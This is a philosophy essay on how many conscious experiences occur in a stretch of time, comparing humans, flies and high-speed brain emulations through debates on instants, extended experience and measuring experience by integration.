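# How many conscious experiences occur in a stretch of time: humans, flies and brain emulations run at high speed

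## What is being counted, and why the answer matters

Philosophers of mind ask how many conscious experiences occur in a stretch of time, and the answer matters to ethics when people compare the lives of very different creatures. People can count headaches and dreams without much trouble, but it is harder to count the experiences in a single waking second. If time is continuous, a person is conscious at infinitely many instants in that second, and the number of experiences could be infinite, a few dozen, one, or indefinite, depending on what counts as a single experience.

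The difficulty grows when minds run at different speeds. A lamp that blinks 100 times a second looks steady to a human, but a fly can see it flicker. Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, puts the human limit at around 60 blinks a second and the limit for flies and some other insects between 200 and 350. Now suppose a simulated human brain runs a thousand times faster than the original and watches the lamp through a very fast camera. In one second by the clock, it would get through 1,000 seconds of brain activity, or nearly 17 minutes, and each blink would take up ten seconds of its simulated life.

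How many experiences does each of the three have in that second? The fly and the simulation might have none, but the counting problem starts from the assumption that they have some.

### The terms

An experience here means one particular occurrence of something felt or perceived. Philosophers call this a token, as opposed to a kind, which can occur many times. Someone who hears the doorbell on Monday and again on Tuesday has two experiences (tokens) of one kind. The question about the lamp is about tokens, but the word doesn't settle where one token stops and the next begins. Most of the difficulty comes from cases like looking at steady light for a second, where there are no obvious divisions like the start and finish of a doorbell's ring.

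An instant, such as noon, is a point of time with no duration, and an interval, such as the lunch hour, is the stretch between two instants. It is disputed whether anyone can experience anything at an instant taken by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) sorts the main accounts into three models. On the cinematic model, the stream of consciousness is a series of experiences that, like the still images of a film, have little or no duration. On the retentional model, each experience is also brief or momentary, but its content extends over the recent past. On the extensional model, the experience itself takes time, so hearing a two-note phrase lasts about as long as the phrase. A defender of the extensional model therefore has a reason to deny that an instant could contain a whole experience, and so to resist inferring infinitely many experiences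 directly from infinitely many instants.

Part of the case for extended experience rests on the specious present, the short interval that a subject seems to perceive all at once as present. We see a friend's arm move when she waves goodbye, but we only infer that the neighbour's dustbin has moved when we find it in the middle of the road. The psychologist William James distinguished this experienced present from the strict or mathematical present, which has no duration, and estimated its length at a few seconds to probably not more than a minute. On his figures, the human's whole second at the lamp fits inside one specious present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty for dividing that second into shorter experiences, because having experiences one after another is not enough for experiencing succession. Someone who hears the note C and then, as a wholly separate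 episode, the note D has not thereby heard C give way to D.

Clock time, or objective duration, is the time that an ideal clock travelling with the subject would record. For all three minds at the lamp it is one second. Felt duration is how long an experience feels while it is going on. A minute in the dentist's chair, for example, can seem endless. Judged duration is how much time the subject believes has passed. Mogensen illustrates the difference between felt and judged duration with someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes throughout, and ever after, that it lasted no more than five. She is surely no better off for her mistake. He also cites studies that give the distinction some support. For sounds of up to half a minute, people's reports of time flying or dragging were unrelated to their estimates of how long the sound lasted, although the two were related at longer durations.

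Comparing felt duration across different minds takes more care. The human, the fly and the simulated brain presumably each find their own pace normal, so the second at the lamp doesn't drag for any of them. Mogensen proposes looking at the psychological variables that make time seem slow or fast within one individual, and asking whether their normal values differ between kinds of mind. On this proposal, "the second is longer for the simulation" means that the simulation's normal values would make time seem slow to an ordinary human.

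The simulated brain is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its processing. Its speed-up factor is the number of seconds of brain activity it simulates per second of clock time, here 1,000. An audiobook played at double speed has a speed-up factor of two, but it sounds rushed because the listener has not sped up. In an emulation the listener speeds up too, so nothing inside the simulation seems hurried and the outside world looks slow.

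### Number, amount and importance

"How much experience does a fly get out of a second?" can be a question about how many experiences the fly has, how much experience it has in total, or how much that experience matters. These questions have different answers. Six unbroken minutes of toothache might be one experience, 360 experiences of a second each, or too continuous to count, but in every case it is six minutes of toothache. The number of experiences also doesn't tell us how bad those minutes are, which depends on how intense the pain is and on whether clock duration or felt duration makes a pain worse.

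Arguments about fast minds often run separate questions together. One such argument is that a fly's eyes resolve faster flicker than ours, so it has more moments in a second, so it has more experience, so a second of its suffering weighs more. Each step needs its own defence. The early steps are easier to defend for the emulation, because by construction it gets through 1,000 seconds of brain activity in one second. The step to moral weight is no easier for the emulation than for the fly. Mogensen, for example, allows that minds may differ in felt duration but denies that the difference as such bears on how well their lives go.

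### Von Baer's month-long lives

In October 1860, in an address for the opening of the Russian Entomological Society, the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed that each creature has its own standard of time. He reckoned that a sense impression takes between a tenth and a sixth of a second to reach consciousness, which gives a person about six "moments of life" in a second and ten at the most. He considered the speed of perception, and of the reaction that follows it, the true and natural measure of a life, and he took the pulse as a rough guide to that speed. A rabbit's heart beats twice as fast as a human's and an ox's a little over half as fast, so he concluded that rabbits live through considerably more than cattle in the same time.

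Von Baer then imagined a human life shortened a thousandfold, from 80 years to 29 days, with pulse and perception quickened to match. Such a person could follow a musket ball in flight. Born at the new moon, he would see the moon grow and shrink, and in old age would tell people that it had gone out for good. If life were instead stretched a thousandfold, with perception slowed to match, it would last 80,000 years and a year would seem to pass in eight and three-quarter hours. If it were stretched another thousandfold, a year would feel like about half a minute. At von Baer's rate of six moments a second, a person would have only 189 perceptions in that year, and the sun would blur into an arc of light across the sky.

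James repeated von Baer's thought experiment, crediting him, in the chapter on the perception of time in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He imagined that we could distinctly note 10,000 events in a second instead of barely ten, a thousandfold increase that happens to match the emulation's speedup. If a life still held the same number of impressions, it might be a thousandth as long, and we would live less than a month.

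He also noticed that minds can vary both in how finely they tell successive events apart and in how quickly their traces of the just-past fade. If discrimination became ten times finer and fading ten times faster, James argued, the specious present would feel as long as it does now and contain as many distinguishable events, but would cover a tenth of the clock time. If only fading sped up, the specious present would shrink, and he thought something like this happened to him in extreme fatigue. In a faithful emulation run at high speed, both change together because everything in the simulated brain speeds up. A fly's quick eye is evidence about how finely it tells events apart, but only weak evidence about how quickly its traces of the just-past fade.

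Neither man had a way of counting experiences. Von Baer's figures were rough, and he supported them partly with an accident in Astrakhan, where a passing sledge knocked him down and he felt the blow but not the landing. More importantly, he and James counted impressions or events that a creature can tell apart, and ten clicks heard in a second might be ten experiences or one experience of ten clicks.

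### What depends on it

If felt duration is the right measure of a life, people may underrate the lifetime welfare of many small, fast animals because they measure those animals' lives in calendar time. This matters even more for digital minds, because computers allow much larger differences in speed.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, defended the principle that where the length of an experience matters morally, the relevant length is its subjective duration. *Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik 2011) quotes a passage in which they suppose that an uploaded mind could be sentient and imagine connecting it to a video camera. If the upload ran a thousand times faster than the original brain, it would perceive the outside world as slowed by a factor of a thousand. This is hard to fault as a description of how things would look to the upload, but it does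 not establish the further claim that a clock second of the upload's pain should weigh as much as a thousand seconds of ours.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) apply the principle in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and they think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than we do, given enough hardware. If such a mind experiences thousands of subjective years in a calendar year, they hold, then subjective time is the correct measure of how much well-being it gains from an extended life. Such a mind could be a "super-beneficiary", their term for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. According to Mogensen's summary, digital minds could have the vast majority of all well-being across future time.

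Speed is only one of their reasons for that conclusion. Digital minds might also be cheap to copy and maintain, and capable of longer and more intense pleasures, so a reader who rejects subjective time can still expect most future welfare to be digital. But the choice of measure would change what a well-meaning owner of computers should do with them. Shulman and Bostrom expect cost to rise roughly in proportion to speed at first, then more steeply near the limits of the technology. If the proportion held up to a factor of 1,000, the hardware for one emulation at that speed could instead run about 1,000 emulations at the ordinary human rate. Either arrangement would produce 1,000 seconds of subjective time for each second on the clock, but measured by clock time, the 1,000 slower emulations would have 1,000 seconds of experience and the single fast one would have one.

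Forecasters have begun to quantify such populations. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey, conducted in February and March 2025, of 67 people, including digital minds researchers, AI and policy specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. It defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. Respondents rated brain simulations the most likely candidates in principle, with a median probability of 88%. Caviola and Saad then asked them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion.

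These numbers should be treated with caution because recruitment probably favoured people who already thought digital minds likely or important. A minority also expected much slower growth: among those who did not answer "never", the mean answer for a billion humans was 89 years. Most respondents doubted that super-beneficiaries, here minds with more than a thousand times human welfare capacity, would contribute much of the total within the first ten years.

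"As much as a thousand humans" is a definite quantity only if there is a rule for converting a fast mind into a number of humans, and the respondents did not share one. Some reasoned that a digital mind could have many more experiences than a human per unit of objective time, and so a greater capacity for welfare. Others pointed out that if welfare scales with objective duration, the extra speed adds nothing. A single emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human might therefore reach the thousand-human mark on the first view, while the second would require about 1,000 such emulations. One respondent wondered whether the total had already been reached, suggesting that today's large language models might have small quantities of experience spread over an enormous number of "person"-moments. The respondent guessed, however, that Caviola and Saad would not count that way.

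## The argument that every second contains infinitely many experiences

The case for infinitely many experiences in a second needs four premises:

1. Time is continuous, so a second contains as many instants as a line contains points.
2. Someone who is conscious throughout a second is conscious at every instant of it.
3. Being conscious at an instant is having an experience at that instant.
4. Experiences at different instants are different experiences.
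5. Therefore, someone who is conscious throughout a second has uncountably many experiences in it.

Premises 3 and 4 work together only if an experience can be complete in an instant. Someone whose toothache lasts from nine until ten has it at 9:15 and still has it at 9:45. We would normally count this as one experience, but the argument implies that there is a separate one at 9:15, at 9:45 and at every instant in between.

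Treanor (2018), in *The Whence and Whither of Experience*, describes the ordinary picture that makes these premises attractive, in which someone who feels the heat of a radiator for five seconds is feeling heat at every instant of those five seconds. He quotes the philosopher Michael Antony, who compares the stream of consciousness to a marble pillar with coloured impurities running along its length. The length stands for time, and the pattern exposed by cutting through the pillar at any point stands for what the person is experiencing at that instant. There is no limit to the number of places where the pillar could be cut.

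The pillar supports premises 2 and 3 but not premise 4. A chair also exists at every instant of an hour, and the hour doesn't contain infinitely many chairs. The pillar gives us a count only if we treat each face as a separate thing. David Hume saw experience this way, holding that every perception is distinct and separable from every other, including those just before and after it. Someone who disagrees can say that the toothache at 9:45 is the same experience as the one at 9:15, still going on. Michael Tye goes further and holds that a whole unbroken period of consciousness is one experience.

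### A second and an hour

An infinite set is countable if we can list its members as first, second, third and so on, without leaving any out. The whole numbers and the fractions are countable, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the points on a line are not. Given any list of instants in a second, each written as a decimal fraction of the second, we can construct an instant that is missing from the list. Its first digit is 5, unless the first entry has 5 in that place, in which case it is 4. We choose its second digit in the same way from the second digit of the second entry, and so on down the list. The resulting decimal differs from every entry in at least one digit, so the instant it represents is not on the list.

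Two infinite sets have the same number of members if we can pair off their members with none left over. We can pair the instant *t* seconds after the start of a second with the instant 3,600*t* seconds after the start of an hour, so that half a second goes with half an hour. Each instant in the second then has exactly one partner in the hour, and each instant in the hour has exactly one partner in the second, so the two contain the same number of instants. If the argument is right and there is one experience per instant, they also contain the same number of experiences.

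Factors other than 3,600 work too. Multiplying by 28,800 pairs the second with eight hours of sleep, and multiplying by about 2.5 billion pairs it with an 80-year life. So we can't use the count to rank any two durations, however much they differ in length.

The argument also gives no way to rank any two minds by their number of experiences. If the human, the fly and the emulation watching the blinking lamp are all conscious throughout the second, each has one experience per instant, so all three have the same number. Counting over the emulation's 1,000 seconds of simulated time gives the same result, because each instant *t* in the real second pairs with the instant 1,000*t* in simulated time. A thousand people watching the lamp have no more experiences between them than one person does, and a person who faints halfway through has as many as someone who stays conscious.

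Mogensen considers what follows if we measure how much pain someone suffers by counting experiences. For a mind whose consciousness is continuous, he sees three possible answers: no number, uncountably many, or exactly one. He finds that each leads to absurd comparisons. If the answer is uncountably many, eight hours of agony contain no more pain experiences than one second of it. On that answer, a mind whose experience comes in separate frames, ten per second, would have fewer experiences in 80 years (about 25 billion) than a continuous mind would have in a thousandth of a second.

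These results do not refute the argument, because a correct count of experiences may be useless for comparing lives. We can still compare a second with an hour by length, using Lebesgue measure.

Denying premise 1 would make the number finite. If the smallest unit of time were the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, a second would contain roughly 2 × 10⁴³ units and an hour 3,600 times as many. Longer periods would then have higher counts, but the three minds at the lamp would still have the same count, because they all live through the same units of physical time. Physicists have not settled whether time has smallest units, and most philosophers who resist the argument reject premise 3 instead.

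### Reasons to think that experience takes time

In *Experience and Time* (2026), Builes and Impagnatiello collect three reasons for thinking that no experience fits into an instant, then argue for the opposite view. They are concerned with basic experiences, which are those a person does not have by having other experiences. Hearing a song isn't basic, because we hear it by hearing its parts, but hearing a single chord might be.

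One reason is that we seem to experience change. Seeing a ball move is different from seeing it in one place while remembering that it was in another, and if we do see the motion, it is natural to think that the seeing is spread over time too. Hoerl, in *A Succession of Feelings, in and of Itself*, finds three different arguments behind variants of the slogan that a succession of experiences is not an experience of succession. Defenders of the retentional model need not accept that the seeing is spread over time, because they think a momentary experience can represent a stretch of time, much as a one-word diary entry can describe a whole day.

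Another reason is that a durationless experience is hard to conceive. We can imagine shorter and shorter pains, but many philosophers resist the idea of a person who exists for a single instant and is in agony at that instant. Galen Strawson assumes this without argument: "One thing I take for granted is that experience takes time." The intuition deserves some weight, but instants are hard to imagine in general, and we don't conclude from that that a moving ball has no position at exactly noon.

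The strongest reason concerns the brain, and Builes and Impagnatiello credit it to Geoffrey Lee. Neurons take time to fire, so the physical process underlying an experience takes time. Lee holds that the experience occupies the same interval as that process. Anyone who thinks the experience is the process has to agree. Those who think only that the process makes the experience occur also have good reason to agree, by analogy with a party, which lasts exactly as long as the guests' activities that make it a party. A dualist, who thinks experiences are something over and above brain processes, could instead say that the experience happens at the end of the process or just after it.

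Lee (2014), in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience*, argues that the way the brain represents time supports treating temporal experiences as atoms with no temporal structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness*, atomists of this kind allow that an experience lasts a short time. Extensionalists hold the more familiar view that experience unfolds alongside the events we perceive. They think experiences have shorter experiences as parts, and that the relations between those parts help to explain how we experience change. For an atomist, if an experience lasts 50 milliseconds, its first 25 milliseconds are part of a brain process but not themselves an experience, so dividing time more finely doesn't produce more experiences.

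Treanor uses the same physical facts to argue against the ordinary picture of experience. If Jones travels around the world from 1 January to 31 December, his trip takes a year, and no trip around the world takes place on any day in March. Similarly, nobody can run in a nanosecond, because running requires too much to happen. Treanor says that such processes occur over time, whereas someone sitting in a chair is sitting there at every moment of the period. If experiences are physical processes, they cannot be wholly present at each instant, as the ordinary picture requires them to be.

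He concludes that the ordinary picture confuses experience with its object. When we keep a hand on the radiator for five seconds, we learn that it is warm throughout, but introspection can't settle whether we experience warmth at every instant. If he is right, a steady feeling of warmth is no evidence for premise 3.

*A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (2026) describes another reason an instant might not be enough for an experience. The ingredients of what seems to be one felt moment might occur at slightly different objective times, so cutting Antony's pillar at any instant would expose only some of them.

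### A minimum duration and an infinite past

Builes and Impagnatiello think that all three reasons support the claim that every basic experience lasts at least some minimum time, *L*. This is stronger than the claim that experiences take some time. Brain processes don't become arbitrarily short, and the note C takes milliseconds to give way to D, not trillionths of a second. Builes and Impagnatiello argue that this minimum, together with a plausible principle about the future, has an absurd consequence.

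They support the principle with a case they call Two Rooms. You are in a closed room staring at a bright red wall, and a perfect duplicate of you is doing the same in an identical room. Everything is the same in both rooms up to and including noon. Just after noon, a bomb destroys the duplicate's room. Was your duplicate conscious at noon?

It seems obvious that the duplicate was conscious at noon, since you were, and nothing had yet happened to him that hadn't happened to you. To strengthen the argument, Builes and Impagnatiello suppose that at noon there is an objective chance of one half that the bomb will go off. If the duplicate is conscious at noon only when the bomb doesn't go off, then at noon there is a one-half chance that he is conscious then. They deny that anyone's present consciousness could be a matter of chance in this way.

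They conclude that whether you are conscious at a time cannot depend wholly on what happens later. More exactly, if you are conscious at a time, some experience that extends no later than that time is enough to make you so. Suppose you have one experience from 0 to 1 second and another from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Both make you conscious at the one-second mark, even though the second continues past it. The principle allows this because the first experience is enough by itself.

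Now put the principle together with the minimum:

1. You are conscious at noon.
2. By the principle, you have an experience that includes noon and extends no later.
3. By the minimum, that experience lasts at least *L*, so it was already going on at *L* before noon.
4. You were therefore conscious at *L* before noon, and the same reasoning applies to that time.

If *L* is 100 milliseconds, 36,000 repetitions take you back to eleven o'clock and about 25 billion take you back 80 years. The repetitions can continue past your birth and past the Big Bang, which would mean that if you are conscious now, you have always been conscious.

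Each step backwards in this argument follows from two general claims about experience. This makes it different from the old puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, because "heap" is a vague word and one grain is too small a difference to matter. If the exact minimum is unclear, we can choose a value of *L* that is certainly short enough, such as half the Planck time, and the regress still works. Builes and Impagnatiello also doubt that consciousness can be vague at all. They quote Jonathan Simon's comparison with a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if there is any glow.

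One reply is that every experience takes time but there is no minimum duration. Consciousness could then begin without a first instant, and at every later moment there would be an experience short enough to fit into the time elapsed. This blocks the regress, but it fits poorly with the evidence about the brain that made extended experience attractive. It also doesn't guarantee a finite count, since it allows infinitely many ever-shorter experiences.

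### Experience at a single instant

Builes and Impagnatiello propose that a basic experience occurs at an instant, and that your physical state at that instant, together with any laws linking mind and matter, determines what the experience is. They call this Time-Slice Internalism. They address the structure of experience, not its quantity, but their proposal provides the support required for premise 3. It also works if time is discrete, in which case each basic experience would occupy one smallest unit of time.

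Their positive case rests largely on the idea that consciousness is a fundamental feature of the world. Other candidates for fundamental properties, such as mass and charge, belong to things at particular times, and whether a particle has a certain charge now doesn't depend on what happens to it afterwards. It would be odd if the basic unit of consciousness lasted, say, 173 milliseconds, because nothing would explain that particular length. They also appeal to the experience of watching a colour gradually change. At each moment you seem to see a particular shade, and your seeing it seems to depend only on your state at that moment.

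Time-Slice Internalism seems to imply that a perfect duplicate of someone in pain would also be in pain, even if it existed for only an instant. It also seems to imply that a duplicate frozen forever in that state would be in pain forever, although it could never flinch or think about the pain. Builes and Impagnatiello reply that such duplicates may be impossible. If physical states have built-in causal powers that necessitate their effects, a duplicate with the same powers as the person's brain would have to carry on as that person does, at least briefly, so it could not vanish after an instant or stay frozen.

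This reply rests on a disputed theory of causal powers, though they argue that anyone who thinks experience depends only on a person's intrinsic state needs that theory anyway. The reply also weakens the case for premise 4. Hume treated successive perceptions as separate things because each could exist without the others. If a momentary pain can occur only as part of a longer stretch, there is less reason to count it as a separate experience.

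They admit that the evidence from neuroscience is perhaps the strongest objection to their view. They answer that scientists learn about consciousness mainly from what people can notice and report, and that noticing and reporting are slow. The evidence would therefore look coarse-grained even if experience were not. This reply shows that the evidence is compatible with instantaneous experiences, but it gives no reason to believe in them.

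### How a defender of extended experience can reply

Phillips (2014), in *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, rejects premise 3 without denying that people are conscious at instants. When a batsman watches a ball travel the length of the wicket in half a second, Phillips thinks the basic fact is the half-second experience. At an instant in the middle, the batsman is experiencing the ball's motion because that instant falls within the longer experience, but no separate experience occurs at that instant. Speed is usually understood in a similar way. A car can be doing 30 miles an hour at noon, but only because of where it is just before and just after noon.

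On this view, what someone is experiencing at an instant can depend on what happens shortly afterwards. Phillips uses this to explain an illusion called the cutaneous rabbit. Experimenters briefly tap a person's arm fifteen times in quick succession: five times at the wrist, five times 10 centimetres towards the elbow and five times another 10 centimetres along. The person feels the taps spread out more or less evenly, as if something were hopping up the arm. If the experimenters stop after the first five, the person feels all five at the wrist, so where the second tap seems to fall depends on later taps.

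Rick Grush proposes that the person first feels the second tap at the wrist, then immediately forgets it and replaces it with a revised version. Barry Dainton proposes that consciousness lags behind the taps long enough to take the later ones into account. Phillips says that there is no fact about where the person feels the second tap apart from the longer experience it belongs to. That experience is of taps at the wrist in the short series and of taps moving up the arm in the long one.

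The same reply can be made to Two Rooms. You and your duplicate were both conscious at noon, he because his last stretch of experience ended then and you because yours continued. Builes and Impagnatiello object that two people who are physically identical until noon would then have different experiences before noon. This consequence is a real drawback, but Phillips already accepts something close to it in the rabbit illusion. The illusion doesn't require him to accept it, though, because Dainton's delay would explain the illusion without letting the future affect the present.

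The harder case is the beginning of consciousness. Suppose the minimum is 100 milliseconds and a fetus's brain begins its first conscious activity. If something destroyed the brain 50 milliseconds later, the fetus would have had no experience at all, but if the brain survives, the fetus was conscious from the start. The defender therefore has to accept that whether the fetus is conscious in those first milliseconds depends wholly on the future.

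This dependence on the future is a more serious problem on some views of consciousness than on others. Whether someone who has just lifted a foot has begun to run also depends on what she does next, and nobody thinks this requires an influence to travel backwards in time. Builes and Impagnatiello suggest that their opponents would do best to treat consciousness as a vague, higher-level process made up of simpler ones, like digestion or photosynthesis. Someone who thinks consciousness is more like electric charge will find the dependence on the future much harder to accept. The comparison with running is also less convincing for agony than for consciousness in general, because it is tempting to insist that the fetus either was or wasn't suffering at that moment.

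### Overlapping stretches

Suppose the defenders of extended experience are right and no experience is shorter than 100 milliseconds. A second is then limited to ten experiences only if they cannot overlap. A 100-millisecond stretch can begin at any instant from the start of the second to the 0.9-second mark. There are uncountably many such starting points, and each begins a different stretch. If every long enough stretch of conscious activity is an experience, a second again contains uncountably many experiences. An hour contains the same number, because we can pair off the starting points as we paired off the instants.

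Some philosophers have independent reasons for believing that extended experiences overlap. Builes and Impagnatiello name John Foster and Dainton among them. Suppose you hear the notes C, D and E. If one experience includes C and D and a separate one includes only E, you never hear D give way to E. If the second experience includes D as well, you hear the change, but D then belongs to both experiences.

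Treanor quotes the philosopher Fred Feldman on the problem this raises for hedonism, the view that pleasure and pain determine how well a life goes. Someone who feels pleasure for five minutes also feels it during the first four minutes, the last four, and indefinitely many other overlapping periods. Adding up the pleasure in all of them would count the same pleasure repeatedly. Feldman therefore supposes that time divides into tiny intervals that don't overlap and leave no gaps, and he adds up the pleasure in those. He concedes that this is somewhat artificial.

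The artificiality of the divisions matters little when we add up an amount of pleasure. Five minutes of steady pleasure come to the same total whether we divide them into seconds or milliseconds. But the number of experiences depends on the intervals we choose. Intervals of 100 milliseconds give ten experiences in a second, and intervals of 10 milliseconds give a hundred. Even with the length fixed, we could start every interval 50 milliseconds later and get a different ten. For the number to be a fact about the person, something other than our choice has to determine where one experience ends and the next begins.

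Changes in what someone perceives can't do this during a second of steady light. Atomism explains why an experience contains no shorter experiences, but leaves open whether a new atom can begin before the last one has finished. Phillips's view has a similar gap, since giving priority to stretches of about half a second doesn't determine where each one starts.

Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts work as a unified whole, does supply a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two of the theory's proponents, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who hold that each experience covers about a hundred milliseconds, not just a few milliseconds or several hours. On their account, experiences are separate snapshots that don't overlap, so a second contains about ten and the stream of consciousness is less continuous than it seems. To support a count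 of this kind, researchers would need evidence that the brain itself separates one experience from the next, not just that experiences take time.

### Many times, few contents

The infinite total in this argument is a number of occasions, so it doesn't imply that a second of experience is unimaginably rich. Someone who stares at an evenly red wall for a second may experience red at uncountably many times, but what she experiences is the same at all of them. The total would be the same for a second spent watching the end of a thriller.

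Experience may have few contents even while it is changing. Treanor takes an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which someone feels freezing cold at dawn and hot by noon, but warms up so slowly that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next. Asked whether she feels cold, she first says yes, then hesitates, and finally says no. On the usual view, her temperature sensation passes through infinitely many values during the morning, but she could tell only a limited number of them apart.

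Even that limited number is not easy to find. She may be unable to tell a first sensation from a second, or the second from a third, but easily tell the first from the third. So we can't sort her sensations into groups whose members all feel alike. We could start at dawn and mark a new step each time the sensation became noticeably warmer than at the last mark. This would give a finite number, but the steps would fall in different places if we started at a different moment.

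*Consciousness & Continuity* distinguishes an experience that presents something as continuous from one whose own felt character is continuous. It discusses the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's example of a pink ice cube, which looks pink down to its smallest regions. But an experience can present something as continuous without being continuous itself, just as the phrase "a smooth slope" describes something continuous using separate letters. The apparent smoothness of a second therefore doesn't show that the experience of it has infinitely many different phases.

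People's reports can't settle the matter either. No one could notice if their experience varied from one microsecond to the next, so a person with ten experiences a second might describe that second in the same words as a person with uncountably many.

Counting distinguishable contents, unlike counting instants, gives different totals for the three minds watching the lamp. The human notices no change during the second, the fly notices the flicker, and the emulation could also watch the light brighten and fade within a single flicker.

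## Measuring the amount of experience instead of counting it

The standard way to avoid infinite counts of experience is to measure how much experience a second contains instead of counting the experiences in it, just as we measure a road's length instead of counting its points, which are equally infinite in number for every road. An hour of toothache then contains 3,600 times as much experience as a second of it, and someone who faints halfway through the second at the lamp has half as much experience in that second as someone who stays awake.

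Pain varies in strength as well as length, so its total has to reflect both. If *i*(*t*) is the intensity of someone's pain at time *t*, the amount of pain between times *a* and *b* is the integral of intensity over that period:

amount of pain = ∫ *i*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = *a* to *t* = *b*

The amount of experience is the area under a graph of intensity against time. A steady pain makes a rectangle, so we multiply its intensity by its duration. Intensity 3 for 60 seconds comes to 180 units, and intensity 5 for 30 seconds comes to 150, so the milder pain is larger in total. A pain that starts at intensity 6 and fades evenly to nothing over 60 seconds makes a triangle, which also has an area of 180 units.

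The integral removes the artificiality that Feldman admitted in his tiny intervals. We cut the period into slices, multiply the length of each slice by the intensity during it, and add up the results. As the slices get thinner, the sum approaches a single value that doesn't depend on where we cut. We don't count overlapping experiences twice, because each part of the period enters the total once. To combine several people's experience, we add their totals, so a thousand people watching the lamp for a second have a thousand seconds of experience between them.

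The arithmetic works only if a pain of intensity 6 is twice as strong as a pain of intensity 3, and a patient's ratings out of ten may not work like that. The amount of pain may also differ from its badness. Mogensen notes that some philosophers think badness rises faster than intensity. If it rose with the square of intensity, the two steady pains would score 540 and 750, and the shorter one would be worse. We could still integrate in that case, using badness instead of intensity.

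Watching a lamp has no obvious intensity, but we can set intensity to 1 whenever someone is conscious and 0 whenever they aren't. The integral is then their total conscious time (the Lebesgue measure of the set of times when they are conscious).

### Why an instant adds nothing

A single instant of a steady pain contributes nothing to the total amount of pain. If the instant at noon contributed some positive amount, however small, every interval containing noon would contribute at least that much. But a short enough interval around noon contributes less than that.

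A second has a size above zero even though each instant in it has size zero. If we divide a period into a list of separate pieces, even an endless list, the sizes of the pieces add up to the size of the whole. But Cantor showed that no list contains every instant in a second, so we can't use this rule to add up the instants' zeros and conclude that the second has size zero.

It does apply to the instants that are fractions of a second, such as a half or two-thirds, because we can list those. We can cover the first with an interval half a millisecond long, the next with a quarter of a millisecond, the next with an eighth, and so on. The intervals add up to one millisecond, and we could make that total as short as we like by shrinking every interval. All the fractional instants together therefore have length zero. A pain that vanished at each of them and continued at every other instant would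 be as large as an uninterrupted one.

A person can feel something at noon even though the total amount of experience at that instant is zero, just as a car doing 30 miles an hour covers no distance at a single instant. The integral requires an intensity at each instant but not a separate experience, so Phillips can use it as easily as Builes and Impagnatiello can.

### Length needs a clock

To measure length, we need to be able to tell when two stretches of time are equally long. Mogensen imagines a mind that feels a constant pain and remembers only the last few milliseconds. In one version it exists for one second, and in another, otherwise identical, it exists for two. We can pair each instant *t* of the shorter life with the instant 2*t* of the longer one. The mind couldn't tell at any of these instants which life it was living, yet the two-second pain seems worse. So we can't work out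 how much pain there is just from how each instant feels and the order in which the instants come.

The choice of clock makes little practical difference when comparing two ordinary humans, but it makes a large difference for the emulation. Suppose all three minds at the lamp have a pain of intensity 3 for the whole second. Each has 3 units of pain if we measure by clock time. If we use simulated brain time instead, the emulation's pain lasts 1,000 seconds and comes to 3,000 units. The fly's total would differ from the human's only if someone constructed a clock for flies. A clock based on flicker limits, for example, would make the fly's second about three to six times as long as ours.

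The total amount of pain depends on which clock we use, because a pain of intensity 3 isn't 3 of anything per second. The intensity stays at 3 when we change clocks, but the measured duration changes, so the total does too. Water from a tap is different because its flow is a rate. A flow of 60 litres a minute is also one litre a second, so we collect the same amount whichever unit we use. Even if we treated intensity as a rate, we would still have to decide whether the emulation suffers 3 units of pain per clock second or 3 per simulated second.

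Mogensen finds a similar circularity in attempts to show that a fast run and a slow run of one simulated life are indistinguishable. We can compare the runs at equal clock times, which favours clock time from the start, or at equal points in the simulated life, which favours subjective time. The mathematics works with either measure, so any reason for preferring one has to come from elsewhere.

### Relativity and proper time

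According to special relativity, observers moving relative to each other can disagree about how much time separates two events, which might seem to make clock time useless for measuring the amount of experience. If an astronaut passes the Earth at 60% of the speed of light and has a headache that lasts 60 minutes by her ship's clock, observers on Earth would find that it lasted 75 minutes.

Mogensen proposes measuring duration by the sufferer's own clock. Physicists call this proper time. For a sufferer moving at a constant speed *v* relative to Earth, it equals the duration measured on Earth multiplied by √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. Here the multiplier is 0.8, so 75 minutes becomes 60. Observers moving at other speeds measure different durations, but they all calculate that 60 minutes pass on the astronaut's clock.

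Someone who flies away at close to the speed of light and returns will have lived through less proper time than a twin who stayed at home, so if both had toothache throughout, the traveller had less of it. Relativity doesn't explain the emulation's extra 999 seconds, because its computer stands beside the human at the lamp, and ideal clocks next to each of them would record the same second. The extra seconds are simulated brain time, which measures how far the brain's activity has progressed.

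### Momentary pains with gaps between them

Pain that comes in bursts can also be measured by its length, as long as each burst takes time. If Ben has ten bursts of pain in a second and each lasts 20 milliseconds, he is in pain for a fifth of that second. An online discussion of Mogensen's argument raised a harder case, in which the bursts take no time.

Suppose Anna is in continuous pain for one second. In the same second, Ben has ten instantaneous pains and is unconscious between them. Measured by length, Anna has one second of pain and Ben has zero. His total would still be zero if he had twenty pains instead of ten, or if he went on like this for 80 years. The difference is just as large if we count pains, because Ben has ten in the second and Anna has infinitely many.

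A total of zero for Ben's pain is hard to accept. If someone throws a perfectly sharp dart at a board, the probability of hitting any particular point is zero, yet the dart hits one. Similarly, Ben's pains occur even though they have zero length, and a doctor who could prevent them without giving anything up seems to have a reason to do so.

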